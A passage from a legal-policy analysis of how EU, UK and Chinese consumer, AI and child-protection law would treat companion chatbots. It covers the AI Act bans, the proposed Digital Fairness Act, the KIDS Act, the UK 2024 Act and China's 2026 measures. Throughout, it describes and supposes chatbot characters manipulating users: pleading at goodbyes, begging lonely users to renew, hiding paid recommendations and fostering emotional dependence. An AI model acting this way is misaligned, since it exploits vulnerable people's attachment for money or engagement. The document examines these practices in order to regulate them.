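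Even without the vulnerability test, the Directive gives some protection to the bereaved man whose companion chatbot offers him paid voice calls late at night because he "shouldn't have to be alone". When deciding whether a practice is aggressive, authorities must consider its timing and persistence, and whether the trader exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the customer's judgement. His wife's recent death would count. But the trader must have been aware of the misfortune, and the man told only the chatbot.

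It is an open question whether a company is "aware" of something its software has processed but no employee has read. If it is not, a company could avoid the rule by never looking at its users' chats, which would make the rule nearly useless against chatbots. The case would be easier if the company's system had labelled the user as bereaved and used the label to time its offers.

A plea to stay in a conversation is a harder case because the user buys nothing, but the Commission's guidance treats a decision to keep using a service as a transactional decision. A regulator would still have to show that the plea significantly impaired the user's freedom to leave. In the experiment by De Freitas and his colleagues, people who received such a plea left after 42 seconds on average, which is weak evidence of an impaired choice. The same plea could have much more effect on someone trying to cancel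 a subscription.

Some rules in the annex forbid tactics similar to those of companion characters. One forbids traders from telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk unless they buy. A character that claims it will disappear unless the user subscribes makes a similar appeal, but a character isn't the trader and has no job, so a court might not apply the rule. Another rule forbids directly urging children to buy things. The line in the Replika complaint, "Maybe someday we'll upgrade to the pro version together", is arguably too indirect to break it.

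Sponsored recommendations are easier for the law to address. The annex forbids businesses from presenting search results without disclosing that someone paid for a product's position. Even if a chatbot's answer doesn't count as a search result, hiding the commercial purpose of a recommendation can be a misleading omission. An operator can comply by clearly labelling the recommendation, but a clear label did little to weaken the effect of the sales talk in the e-book experiment.

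### The two bans in the AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since 2 February 2025. Two of its bans concern manipulation, and a regulator has to prove every element of at least one of them to establish a violation.

| Element | Article 5(1)(a), manipulation | Article 5(1)(b), exploiting vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
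| Effect on behaviour | Has the aim or effect of materially distorting it, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | Has the aim or effect of materially distorting it |
| Resulting decision | One the person would not otherwise have taken | No separate requirement |
| Harm | Significant harm, caused or reasonably likely, to that person, another person or a group | Significant harm, caused or reasonably likely, to that person or another person |

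The fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI therapy under the EU AI Act* reads the phrase "the objective, or the effect" to mean that a company can break the ban on exploiting vulnerability without intending to. The ban on manipulation is less clear about intent because it includes the word "purposefully". However, the Commission's 2025 guidelines on Article 5 accept that a system can pick up manipulative techniques from training data or human feedback. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the guidelines also make providers responsible for not releasing systems that are reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way.

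The bereaved man probably falls outside the ban on exploiting vulnerability. He is neither a child nor disabled, and the preamble's examples of social or economic vulnerability are extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority. A regulator would have to rely on the ban on manipulation instead. Someone deep in debt has a better claim to protection under both bans.

### Is emotional upselling a "significant harm"?

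The preamble to the AI Act refers to important effects on physical health, psychological health or financial interests, and says that harm can build up over time. The guidelines tell authorities to consider how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are.

By these factors, one €70 subscription bought after a tearful message would almost certainly not qualify, because the buyer loses a modest sum once and can cancel before the next payment. A monthly charge of €40 could qualify if it repeatedly left a disabled person short of rent money, because the loss would be recurrent and serious for that person. The $18,000 that one customer of the Chattee apps spent on in-app currency could also qualify, but only if the app's manipulation caused the spending, which the leaked records don't show.

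Companies could also make a lot of money by causing many users small losses. The ban on manipulation expressly covers harm to a group, so a regulator might argue for adding the losses together. The company would reply that thousands of minor losses are still minor, and the wording of the ban doesn't settle which reading is right.

A case based on psychological harm may be easier to make. The guidelines give the example of a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, encourages addiction-like behaviour and may contribute to suicide. The upselling would then be only part of the case, perhaps as evidence of why the company encouraged the dependence.

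Most emotional upselling therefore seems to fall below the threshold. The Act's preamble also exempts common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, if they comply with other laws, so an operator accused of pressuring customers would first have to show that it had obeyed consumer law. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report by the European consumers' organisation BEUC, refers to the Act's "feeble safeguards" against manipulation and dependency. That description is fair for ordinary sales pressure. But a high threshold is arguably justified in a law with such large fines, because it keeps regulators from treating every clumsy sales message as a prohibited use of AI.

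### Italy's fine on Replika's maker

Mills reports that Italy's data protection authority fined Luka €5 million in 2025 under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), not under consumer law or the AI Act. The authority objected that Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for processing users' data, given them adequate privacy information or checked their ages. It did not decide whether Replika's characters manipulated anyone into buying a subscription.

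Data protection law can still restrict manipulation indirectly. Under the GDPR, a company that wants to use information about someone's health or sex life for marketing generally needs their explicit consent. An operator that used messages about depression to time its upgrade offers would need that consent, and a regulator could demand records showing how it chose the timing. The GDPR does not give this special protection to messages about loneliness or unpaid bills, though they may be just as useful to a seller.

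### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the 2005 Directive with a regulation, which applies in every member state without national legislation. The Commission argues in the explanatory memorandum that the Directive predates subscription-based digital services, in-app purchases and the attention economy. The Act would keep the Directive's tests and add specific duties. Breaking one of these duties would automatically count as unfair, so a regulator wouldn't also have to prove that the breach had distorted anyone's behaviour.

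The name "Digital Fairness Act" is misleading, because the proposal also covers sales in shops and on doorsteps. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) suggest calling it the Unfair Commercial Practices Regulation instead. The Commission estimates that the proposed measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer harm a year, including the value of lost time, or about €30 for each person in the EU.

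Several of the duties match features that auditors have found in companion apps.

| Practice | Law in force | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing items only in gems or coins | Unlawful if it misleads consumers | Apps must show the real-money value, and currencies stay off for minors unless a parent approves |
| Selling random draws | Unlawful if misleading or aggressive | Apps must disclose the odds and let adults disable the draws; a ban for under-18s |
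| Turning a free trial into a paid subscription | Traders must disclose the terms | The customer must actively accept the paid plan |
| Making cancellation difficult | Heavy obstacles can be an aggressive practice | Customers must be able to cancel online in a few clicks, and traders must send renewal reminders |
| Asking people again and again to reverse a decision | Unlawful if misleading or aggressive | Always banned |
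| Rewarding daily streaks | Unlawful if it fails the general tests | Users must be able to switch them off |

Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, describes the rules on subscriptions and random draws and adds that subscribers would keep a right to reach a human. Requiring customers to agree before a trial becomes a paid plan would reverse the usual arrangement, in which customers who forget about a trial start paying. The American subscription law permits that arrangement if the seller discloses it and obtains consent at the start.

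The price rule in Article 14 would make in-app currencies easier to understand, but bundles could still mislead customers. If an app sells gems only in fixed bundles, a customer with no gems may have to spend more than an item's accurately labelled price. National authorities have argued since March 2025 that existing consumer law already requires games to show prices in real money and discourages bundles that force unwanted purchases. For adults, the main benefit of Article 14 may be to settle whether the law requires prices in real money.

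### A wider definition of vulnerability

Article 5(3) of the proposal would update the old test, which is based on infirmity, age and credulity, by replacing infirmity with disability and adding "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) traces that phrase to the existing rules on aggressive practices, which require authorities to consider whether a trader has exploited someone's misfortune.

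The change would let regulators assess any practice, including misleading ones, from the standpoint of people in that situation. A companion chatbot's claim that it "truly cares" might deceive the average person whose husband died last week, even if it doesn't deceive the average user. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as from a category such as age.

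Whether ordinary loneliness would count is less clear. A lonely evening is hardly a circumstance of great gravity, but a companion chatbot's sales messages may work best then. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that financial pressure, exhaustion, distress and loneliness can all change how people respond to a seller, and that companies can infer these states from behaviour. Domínguez de Olazábal works for European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups.

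Some legal scholars want to go further and treat every online consumer as potentially vulnerable. In a policy brief published before the proposal, DSA Observatory (2026) urged the Commission to acknowledge "structural digital asymmetry", the advantage a company has over all its customers, however sensible, because it designs the interface, records what they do and tests what works on them. That description fits companion apps well. But if everyone counted as vulnerable, the term would no longer help regulators single out the people who need extra protection, and companies would find it harder to tell ordinary persuasion from an offence.

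### Manipulative interfaces

Article 10 would forbid any trader with an online interface to design or run it in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distorts their economic behaviour. The EU's Digital Services Act already has a similar rule, but only for online platforms that publish or spread what their users provide, such as social networks and marketplaces. An app whose operator supplies all the characters probably isn't such a platform.

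A large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X" is plainly part of an interface, but it is less clear that a chatbot's sentences are. A regulator could argue that customers use the service through conversation, so a character that begs for money is part of the interface. The company might reply that the interface is only the window around the text. The general ban on unfair practices would apply either way, but the regulator would have more to prove if it had to rely on that ban alone.

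The blacklist accompanying Article 10 avoids some of these arguments. According to Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026), it contains ten practices, including fake notifications and free trials that quietly become subscriptions. Stanciuc also mentions false claims of low stock and pre-ticked boxes. A companion that repeatedly pleaded with a customer not to cancel would come close to the blacklisted practice of pressing people to reverse a decision. An alert that a character "misses you" might count as a fake notification, although it may lead to a real message.

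The Commission could add digital practices to the list without a new law. That would be useful for regulating chatbots, whose tactics change quickly. But it would also let the Commission create outright bans, and the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts disputes over how far EU lawmakers may delegate such decisions.

### Simulated relationships and the off switch

Article 17, on addictive design, is the provision most directly aimed at companion apps. It covers autoplay, endless scrolling, engagement streaks and what Domínguez de Olazábal calls "certain AI interactions". In *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a report on a leaked draft, the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网 describes these as interactions with AI systems that use simulated relationships to prolong contact with the user.

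The main duty is to let people turn such features off if the company designed them to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably have foreseen that they would. Article 17 wouldn't ban simulated relationships for adults or require operators to keep them off by default.

An app still works when its streaks are turned off, but the simulated relationship is the main reason people use a companion chatbot. Very few users would be satisfied with a switch that turned the character into a plain assistant. A switch would be more useful if it kept the character friendly but stopped it from expressing hurt at goodbyes, sending jealous notifications and ending every reply with a question. Article 17's effect will depend on whether regulators insist on that kind of switch.

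The Commission considered making companies disable attention-maximising features by default for everyone. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that it rejected the idea partly because it was likely to disrupt business models and consumers' experience. The concern about consumers' experience has some force, since a person who pays for an affectionate companion doesn't want it to be cold by default. In The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026), Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, presents the proposal as giving consumers "more choice and control".

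Domínguez de Olazábal objects that this leaves users to protect themselves, and predicts confusing settings like those on cookie banners. In the Commission's public consultation, 58 per cent of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to stay off until people opted in. Respondents chose to take part, and the figure leaves out those who opposed action, so it doesn't measure public opinion. The objection seems especially strong for companion apps, because the people most attached to a character have the most reason to want its affection and may be the least likely to look for a setting that reduces it.

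A company could even argue that a manipulative feature was lawful because users could have switched it off. Domínguez de Olazábal wants the text to rule out this defence by making clear that the general bans on manipulation still apply. Article 29 would ban any conduct that undermines the new duties, including through interface design, so it may cover a character that pleads with its user not to use the off switch.

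Other critics think Article 17 goes too far. ITIF (2026), the think tank that published Ambrose's report on chatbot safety, argues that the Commission has no clinical evidence that the listed features cause addiction, and that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could apply equally to books and television. The evidence of clinical addiction is indeed weak, but a rule that lets people turn off a feature needs less justification than a ban, and the goodbye experiments show that a chatbot's wording can keep people in a conversation after they have tried to leave. Its objection that the definition is vague is stronger, because an operator can't easily tell when an evening with a companion becomes excessive.

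### Limits on profiling

Profiling means using software to predict things about a person from their data. Article 12 would forbid traders from aiming profile-based advertising at anyone they know "with reasonable certainty" to be a minor, or basing it on the GDPR's special categories of data, such as health, religion and sexual orientation. Online platforms already face similar limits under the Digital Services Act.

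In its impact assessment, the Commission favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but Article 12 omits it. Debt and bereavement are not special categories of data, so under the proposal an advertiser could target someone because a chatbot had inferred that they were short of money, unless a regulator could show that the practice was unfair under the general tests. Meta's voluntary list of excluded topics has much the same gap, whereas OpenAI's advertising rules cover both debt and bereavement.

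One argument for leaving out the wider ban is that companies would have to identify vulnerable customers to obey it, and so might collect more intimate data. The argument is weaker for chatbots, because users volunteer this information. A company could also avoid using signs of distress to select advertisements, which wouldn't require it to identify anyone.

Article 13 would stop traders from using profiling to set personalised prices in a way that is reasonably likely to cause harm, when they know with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Neither article would require traders to process extra personal data to find out whether a customer is either. This protects privacy. The Commission leaves age checks to the KIDS Act.

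But the "reasonable certainty" threshold also gives companies a reason not to learn more about their users. If a companion app's software estimates a 70 per cent chance that a user is 15, the operator could argue that this isn't reasonable certainty and that it has no duty to investigate further. Similarly, no rule yet settles whether a company "knows" about a bereavement when a user mentions it to a character. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog concludes that the bans are narrower than the headlines suggest.

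### Who would enforce it, and with what fines?

For now, national authorities enforce consumer law. The Commission wants to investigate some large cross-border cases itself and to fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover. It can do this only if the rules apply directly, which is the main reason for replacing a directive with a regulation, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. In cross-border cases that national authorities handle, the maximum fine would remain at least 4 per cent of turnover in the countries concerned.

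A fine set as a percentage of turnover is a much greater threat to Meta or OpenAI than to a typical companion app. Even if Character.AI matched its best monthly revenue all year, 6 per cent of its turnover would be about $3.8 million, less than Italy fined Luka. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million regardless of turnover, so data protection law may remain the greater financial risk for small operators.

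The Digital Fairness Act would apply 12 months after it entered into force. The Digital Services Act took 23 months from proposal to entry into force. At the same pace, the new rules would begin to apply in autumn 2029.

### The KIDS Act and emotional dependency

The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* could give children stronger protection than adults. Article 14 would apply to AI companions and general conversational chatbots that minors can use. Providers would have to avoid features and behaviour that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*).

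In Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* (2026), technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen says that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors. That is broader than the duty Roeingh describes, which permits emotional engagement and targets dependency. Under that duty, a chatbot could still comfort a lonely 14-year-old, but acting upset when she left or presenting itself as irreplaceable would be much harder to justify.

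Many cases will be harder to judge. A character may tell a child that it missed her, promise always to be there and invite her to come back and talk. Each message may look harmless, but over several months the messages together could lead her to rely on the character instead of other people. The same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. Providers would have to assess these risks before release, when nobody has yet used the product for months, and keep monitoring them after it.

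The smallest companies would be exempt from the monitoring duty. That spares them some expense, but very small teams can launch new companion apps, and a small company can have many young users. Article 14 also doesn't expressly cover how developers train their models, although rewarding a model for engagement can produce clingy behaviour. Regulators would have to detect that behaviour in the finished product.

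Another part of Article 14 would, by default, stop a chatbot from using what a minor had said in earlier conversations, except where safety required it. The Commission explains in the proposal's preamble that persistent memory lets systems accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns. The rule would also make selling harder. If a boy told a companion chatbot on Monday that his classmates had left him out, the chatbot couldn't use this on Tuesday to persuade him to buy something. The rule might be less effective in an app that shows one endless chat, because regulators would first have to decide where one conversation ends and the next begins.

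Forgetting can also put a child in danger. Roeingh gives the example of a child who discloses suicidal thoughts one evening. If the chatbot has forgotten the disclosure by the next day, it may treat a worrying remark as a casual one. The safety exception addresses this objection in principle, but a provider can only use a disclosure it has stored, and it may not know at the time which disclosures will matter. The provider could keep warning signs in a separate record that only its safety system can read. The character would then respond carefully to a child in crisis without being able to bring up last night's conversation to make her feel close to it or to sell her a subscription.

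## What do the United Kingdom and China require?

British consumer law already recognises that people can be vulnerable because of their circumstances, a protection that the European Commission has only proposed. This law is general and applies to a companion app just as it does to a gym or a furniture shop. China has written rules specifically for AI that imitates a person and maintains an emotional relationship with the user.

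### Unfair selling in the United Kingdom

The UK's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* bans misleading and aggressive practices in terms similar to the EU's 2005 Directive. The test is again whether a practice is likely to change the average consumer's decision. A company can mislead people by presenting true information deceptively or by hiding a message's commercial purpose. A companion character that recommended a restaurant without disclosing that the recommendation was paid for could therefore break the law, even if the food was good.

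The British Act also treats undue influence as aggressive, but it omits the Directive's requirement that the trader was aware of a customer's misfortune. Under the Act, authorities must consider the timing of a practice and whether it exploits any vulnerability. A company might still argue that it can't exploit a weakness it doesn't know about.

The UK also keeps the Directive's more protective test for groups whose vulnerability a trader could foresee, but it defines vulnerability more widely. The Act lists age, physical or mental health, credulity and "the circumstances they are in" as possible sources of vulnerability, and this provision took effect in April 2025. MyLawyer's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, a guide for businesses, gives recent unemployment, divorce and bereavement as examples of such circumstances.

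The EU proposal would cover only circumstances grave enough to impair someone's judgement. British law has no such threshold, so it should be easier to argue that ordinary loneliness counts as a vulnerability. An operator that advertises its companion as a cure for loneliness would struggle to claim that it didn't foresee lonely customers.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the national consumer regulator, can decide that a company has broken these rules and fine it up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover without going to court. The law firm Ashurst's *Free agent?* points out that this power covers the actions of AI agents as well as people. For a company that earned Character.AI's best monthly revenue every month for a year, the maximum fine would be about $6.4 million, compared with $3.8 million under the EU proposal.

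### The regulator's guidance on AI agents

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) that they are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company supplied it. An operator that licenses a model therefore can't avoid responsibility by blaming the developer's training. The CMA also expects businesses to test their agents, monitor them and fix problems quickly, especially when the agents deal with vulnerable customers.

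In one example, the CMA says a service that uses an agent to find the cheapest deals should disclose how much of the market it has searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers. A flight-booking chatbot that hid its sponsors, as many did in Wu and colleagues' tests, would not meet this standard.

The other examples concern marketing, refunds and customer queries. The guidance doesn't mention companion apps or emotional attachment, so we can only infer from the Act how the CMA would treat a character's pleas.

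### Subscriptions from January 2027

The Act also contains new rules on subscriptions, but they have not yet taken effect. The government first planned to introduce them in spring 2026, then postponed them to spring 2027. In August it brought the date forward to January 2027, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Consumer Law Revolution continues* (2026). In early December the details were still in draft regulations that needed Parliament's approval.

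Mann (2026), in *UK PM plans end to ‘subscription traps’*, reports that people in the UK have about 155 million active subscriptions and spend an estimated £1.6 billion a year on unwanted ones. At the government's average of £14 a month, that is about 9.5 million subscriptions, or 6 per cent of the total.

Companies will have to give clearer information before customers sign up, send regular reminders and make it easier to leave. Lewis Silkin says the reminders matter particularly before a trial, or a contract of 12 months or more, renews automatically. Customers will also have 14 days to cancel after such a renewal. The American subscription statute requires neither reminders nor a cooling-off period.

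Reed Smith reports that customers can't waive this later cooling-off right, and that those who use it are entitled to a proportionate refund. If a free trial turns into a £60 annual subscription and the customer cancels ten days later, a refund based on the time remaining would be about £58. Someone who kept a companion app after a bad night would have two weeks to reconsider, though the character could ask them to stay during that time.

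The cooling-off right at the start of a contract is weaker. Subscription Compass' *Digital subscriptions and apps* explains that, under the draft regulations, buyers of digital content lose this right once supply begins if they expressly agreed to this and acknowledged the loss. Most people who buy an app want to use it at once, so many will probably agree.

The draft guidance also limits the rules to contracts made on or after 1 January 2027, according to Subscription Compass' *UK subscription rules January 2027*. The rules would not cover people already paying for a companion app by then, who may be the most attached to it.

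### China's rules for human-like AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft of the Interim Measures for the Administration of AI Anthropomorphic Interaction Services on 27 December 2025. It issued the final version with four other government bodies on 10 April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July.

The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, unless these involve continuing emotional interaction. They therefore don't usually cover a shopping assistant that secretly favours a sponsor. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) adds that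 the measures probably don't apply to providers based abroad.

Two of the prohibitions are relevant to emotional selling. Providers may not cater to users so much that they cause emotional dependence or addiction and damage users' real relationships. They also may not use psychological manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their lawful rights and interests. In addition, providers may not make it a goal of their service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence.

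The final rule on manipulation is narrower than the draft, which prohibited "emotional traps" that led to unreasonable decisions, even if they harmed no one's rights. The final list of prohibitions also omits the draft's ban on false promises that seriously affected users' behaviour. A character's false promise of a more intimate relationship after payment would have been an obvious target of that ban.

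If a provider notices signs of dependence, it must remind the user, for example with a pop-up, that the replies come from AI. After every two hours of continuous use, it must also remind every user to watch the time. These reminders have the same weakness as those in New York and California, because most users already know they are talking to software.

The measures don't expressly forbid providers from pressuring adults into spending. The closest rule requires a provider to step in and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact when it finds clear signs that the user faces or has suffered a major loss of property. This clearly covers a user who tells a companion that a fraudster is emptying her bank account. It is less clear whether the rule covers someone like the Chattee customer who spent $18,000 on in-app currency, since the provider would have to regard its own revenue as the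 customer's loss. Some users would also hate for a relative to learn what they had bought.

The rule on leaving is much more precise. When a user asks to leave by clicking, speaking or typing a keyword, the provider must stop the service promptly and may not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction. All six tactics in De Freitas and colleagues' audit of goodbyes would seem to break this rule, including the appeal to curiosity that American and European law might miss. A regulator wouldn't have to show that the user lost money or felt manipulated. But the rule doesn't mention cancelling a payment.

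### Minors and older people in China

Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and they need a parent's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14. They must have a mode for minors that lets parents limit spending, block particular characters and receive safety alerts. The ban on virtual partners is stricter than the EU's proposed KIDS Act, which would restrict features likely to create dependence.

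Older people get much weaker protection. Providers must guide them in healthy use, display risks prominently and answer their requests for help promptly. The draft would also have banned services that imitate an older user's relatives. The ban would have stopped an app from selling coins through an imitation grandson, but it would also have stopped a widow from taking comfort in talking to an imitation of her husband. The final measures omit the ban and encourage companionship for older people.

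### Penalties and enforcement in China

Where no other Chinese law sets a penalty, regulators can issue a warning, order changes and suspend new registrations. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can order it to stop the service and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The maximum rises to 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, if the violation has harmed someone's life or health. Such fines are trivial for a large company compared with an order to close its product. Regulators also have some control before a launch, because providers must submit a safety assessment and app stores must check that they have.

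No fine or other penalty under the measures is publicly known so far, but the largest companies have already reacted. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that Tencent's Yuanbao shut down its user-made characters on 30 June, and that Doubao and Qwen followed around 15 July. In March, Doubao had about 345 million monthly users and Qwen about 166 million.

Some users lost characters they had talked to for years, including imitations of dead relatives. Their distress resembled that of Replika users after the app changed in 2023. The rules were meant to protect attached users, but they also hurt some of them. Some parents, however, were relieved.

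The closures also don't show that manipulation has declined. ByteDance, which runs Doubao, directed users to its own companion app, Maoxiang, and smaller apps kept running. Maoxiang's privacy policy of 15 July said only that the app "may" require age verification. Just Security points out that the safety assessment has no separate category for emotional dependence, so a provider could complete it without measuring the problem the rules were written to address.

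### A plea to renew

Suppose a lonely, divorced woman of 50 has paid £60 for a year's subscription to a companion app, ending on 1 March 2027. At midnight a week before it ends, the app's character writes, "Please renew. I can't bear to lose you," and she renews. A Chinese woman receives the same message from a Chinese app.

In the UK, the CMA could treat the message as undue influence, because the operator controls a character the user is attached to and uses that attachment late at night. If the operator should have foreseen that lonely people would be especially vulnerable, the CMA would ask how the message affects an average lonely customer. The CMA wouldn't need to prove that anyone intended to exploit her.

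The hardest thing to show is that the message significantly limited her ability to make an informed decision and was likely to change that decision. The operator could cite the experiment in which begging made people more inclined to quit an app. But those people had only read about an unfamiliar chatbot, so comparing the operator's own renewal rates with and without such messages would provide much better evidence. The case would also be easier if the message had falsely said that the operator would delete the character, because the CMA could check that claim.

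Since the woman actively bought another year in 2027, she would probably have a new contract under the new subscription rules. She could still have given up her initial cooling-off right by agreeing to immediate access. If her old subscription had renewed automatically, the new rules probably wouldn't apply, because she made that contract in 2026.

In China, the message looks like psychological manipulation, but a regulator would also have to show that renewing was unreasonable and harmed her lawful rights and interests. That is doubtful if she can afford the price and enjoys the conversations. A case about the whole app would be stronger. If the app's records showed that the company wanted users to become dependent, the regulator could act without proving anything about this renewal.

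Her loneliness makes little difference under the Chinese measures, because their special protections are for minors and older people. Dong and Wang (2026), two Chinese legal scholars, criticise the measures because they identify vulnerable groups by a single criterion, and want to add a person's mental state. That could help a lonely or bereaved adult, although providers might have to collect more intimate information to assess mental state.

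Small changes to the case produce different results.

| Change | United Kingdom | China's measures |
|---|---|---|
| The character only begs her not to end the evening's chat | Doubtful, because nobody has asked her to buy anything | Forbidden once she has asked to leave |
| She is 15, and the character is her virtual boyfriend | Her age counts as a vulnerability | The app may not offer her this character at all |
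| A shopping assistant hides that a sponsor paid for its advice | Unlawful if likely to change a purchase | Outside the measures without continuing emotional interaction |
| She forgets that a free trial will become a paid year | For contracts made from January 2027, a reminder and 14 days to cancel | No rule on renewals |

In the United Kingdom, the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* provides for customers to claim redress when an aggressive or misleading practice was a significant factor in their decision to pay. Ministers can make regulations that let customers undo the contract or claim damages, including for distress. The Chinese measures require providers to handle users' complaints but create no right to a refund, so the Chinese woman would have to rely on some other law to recover what she paid.
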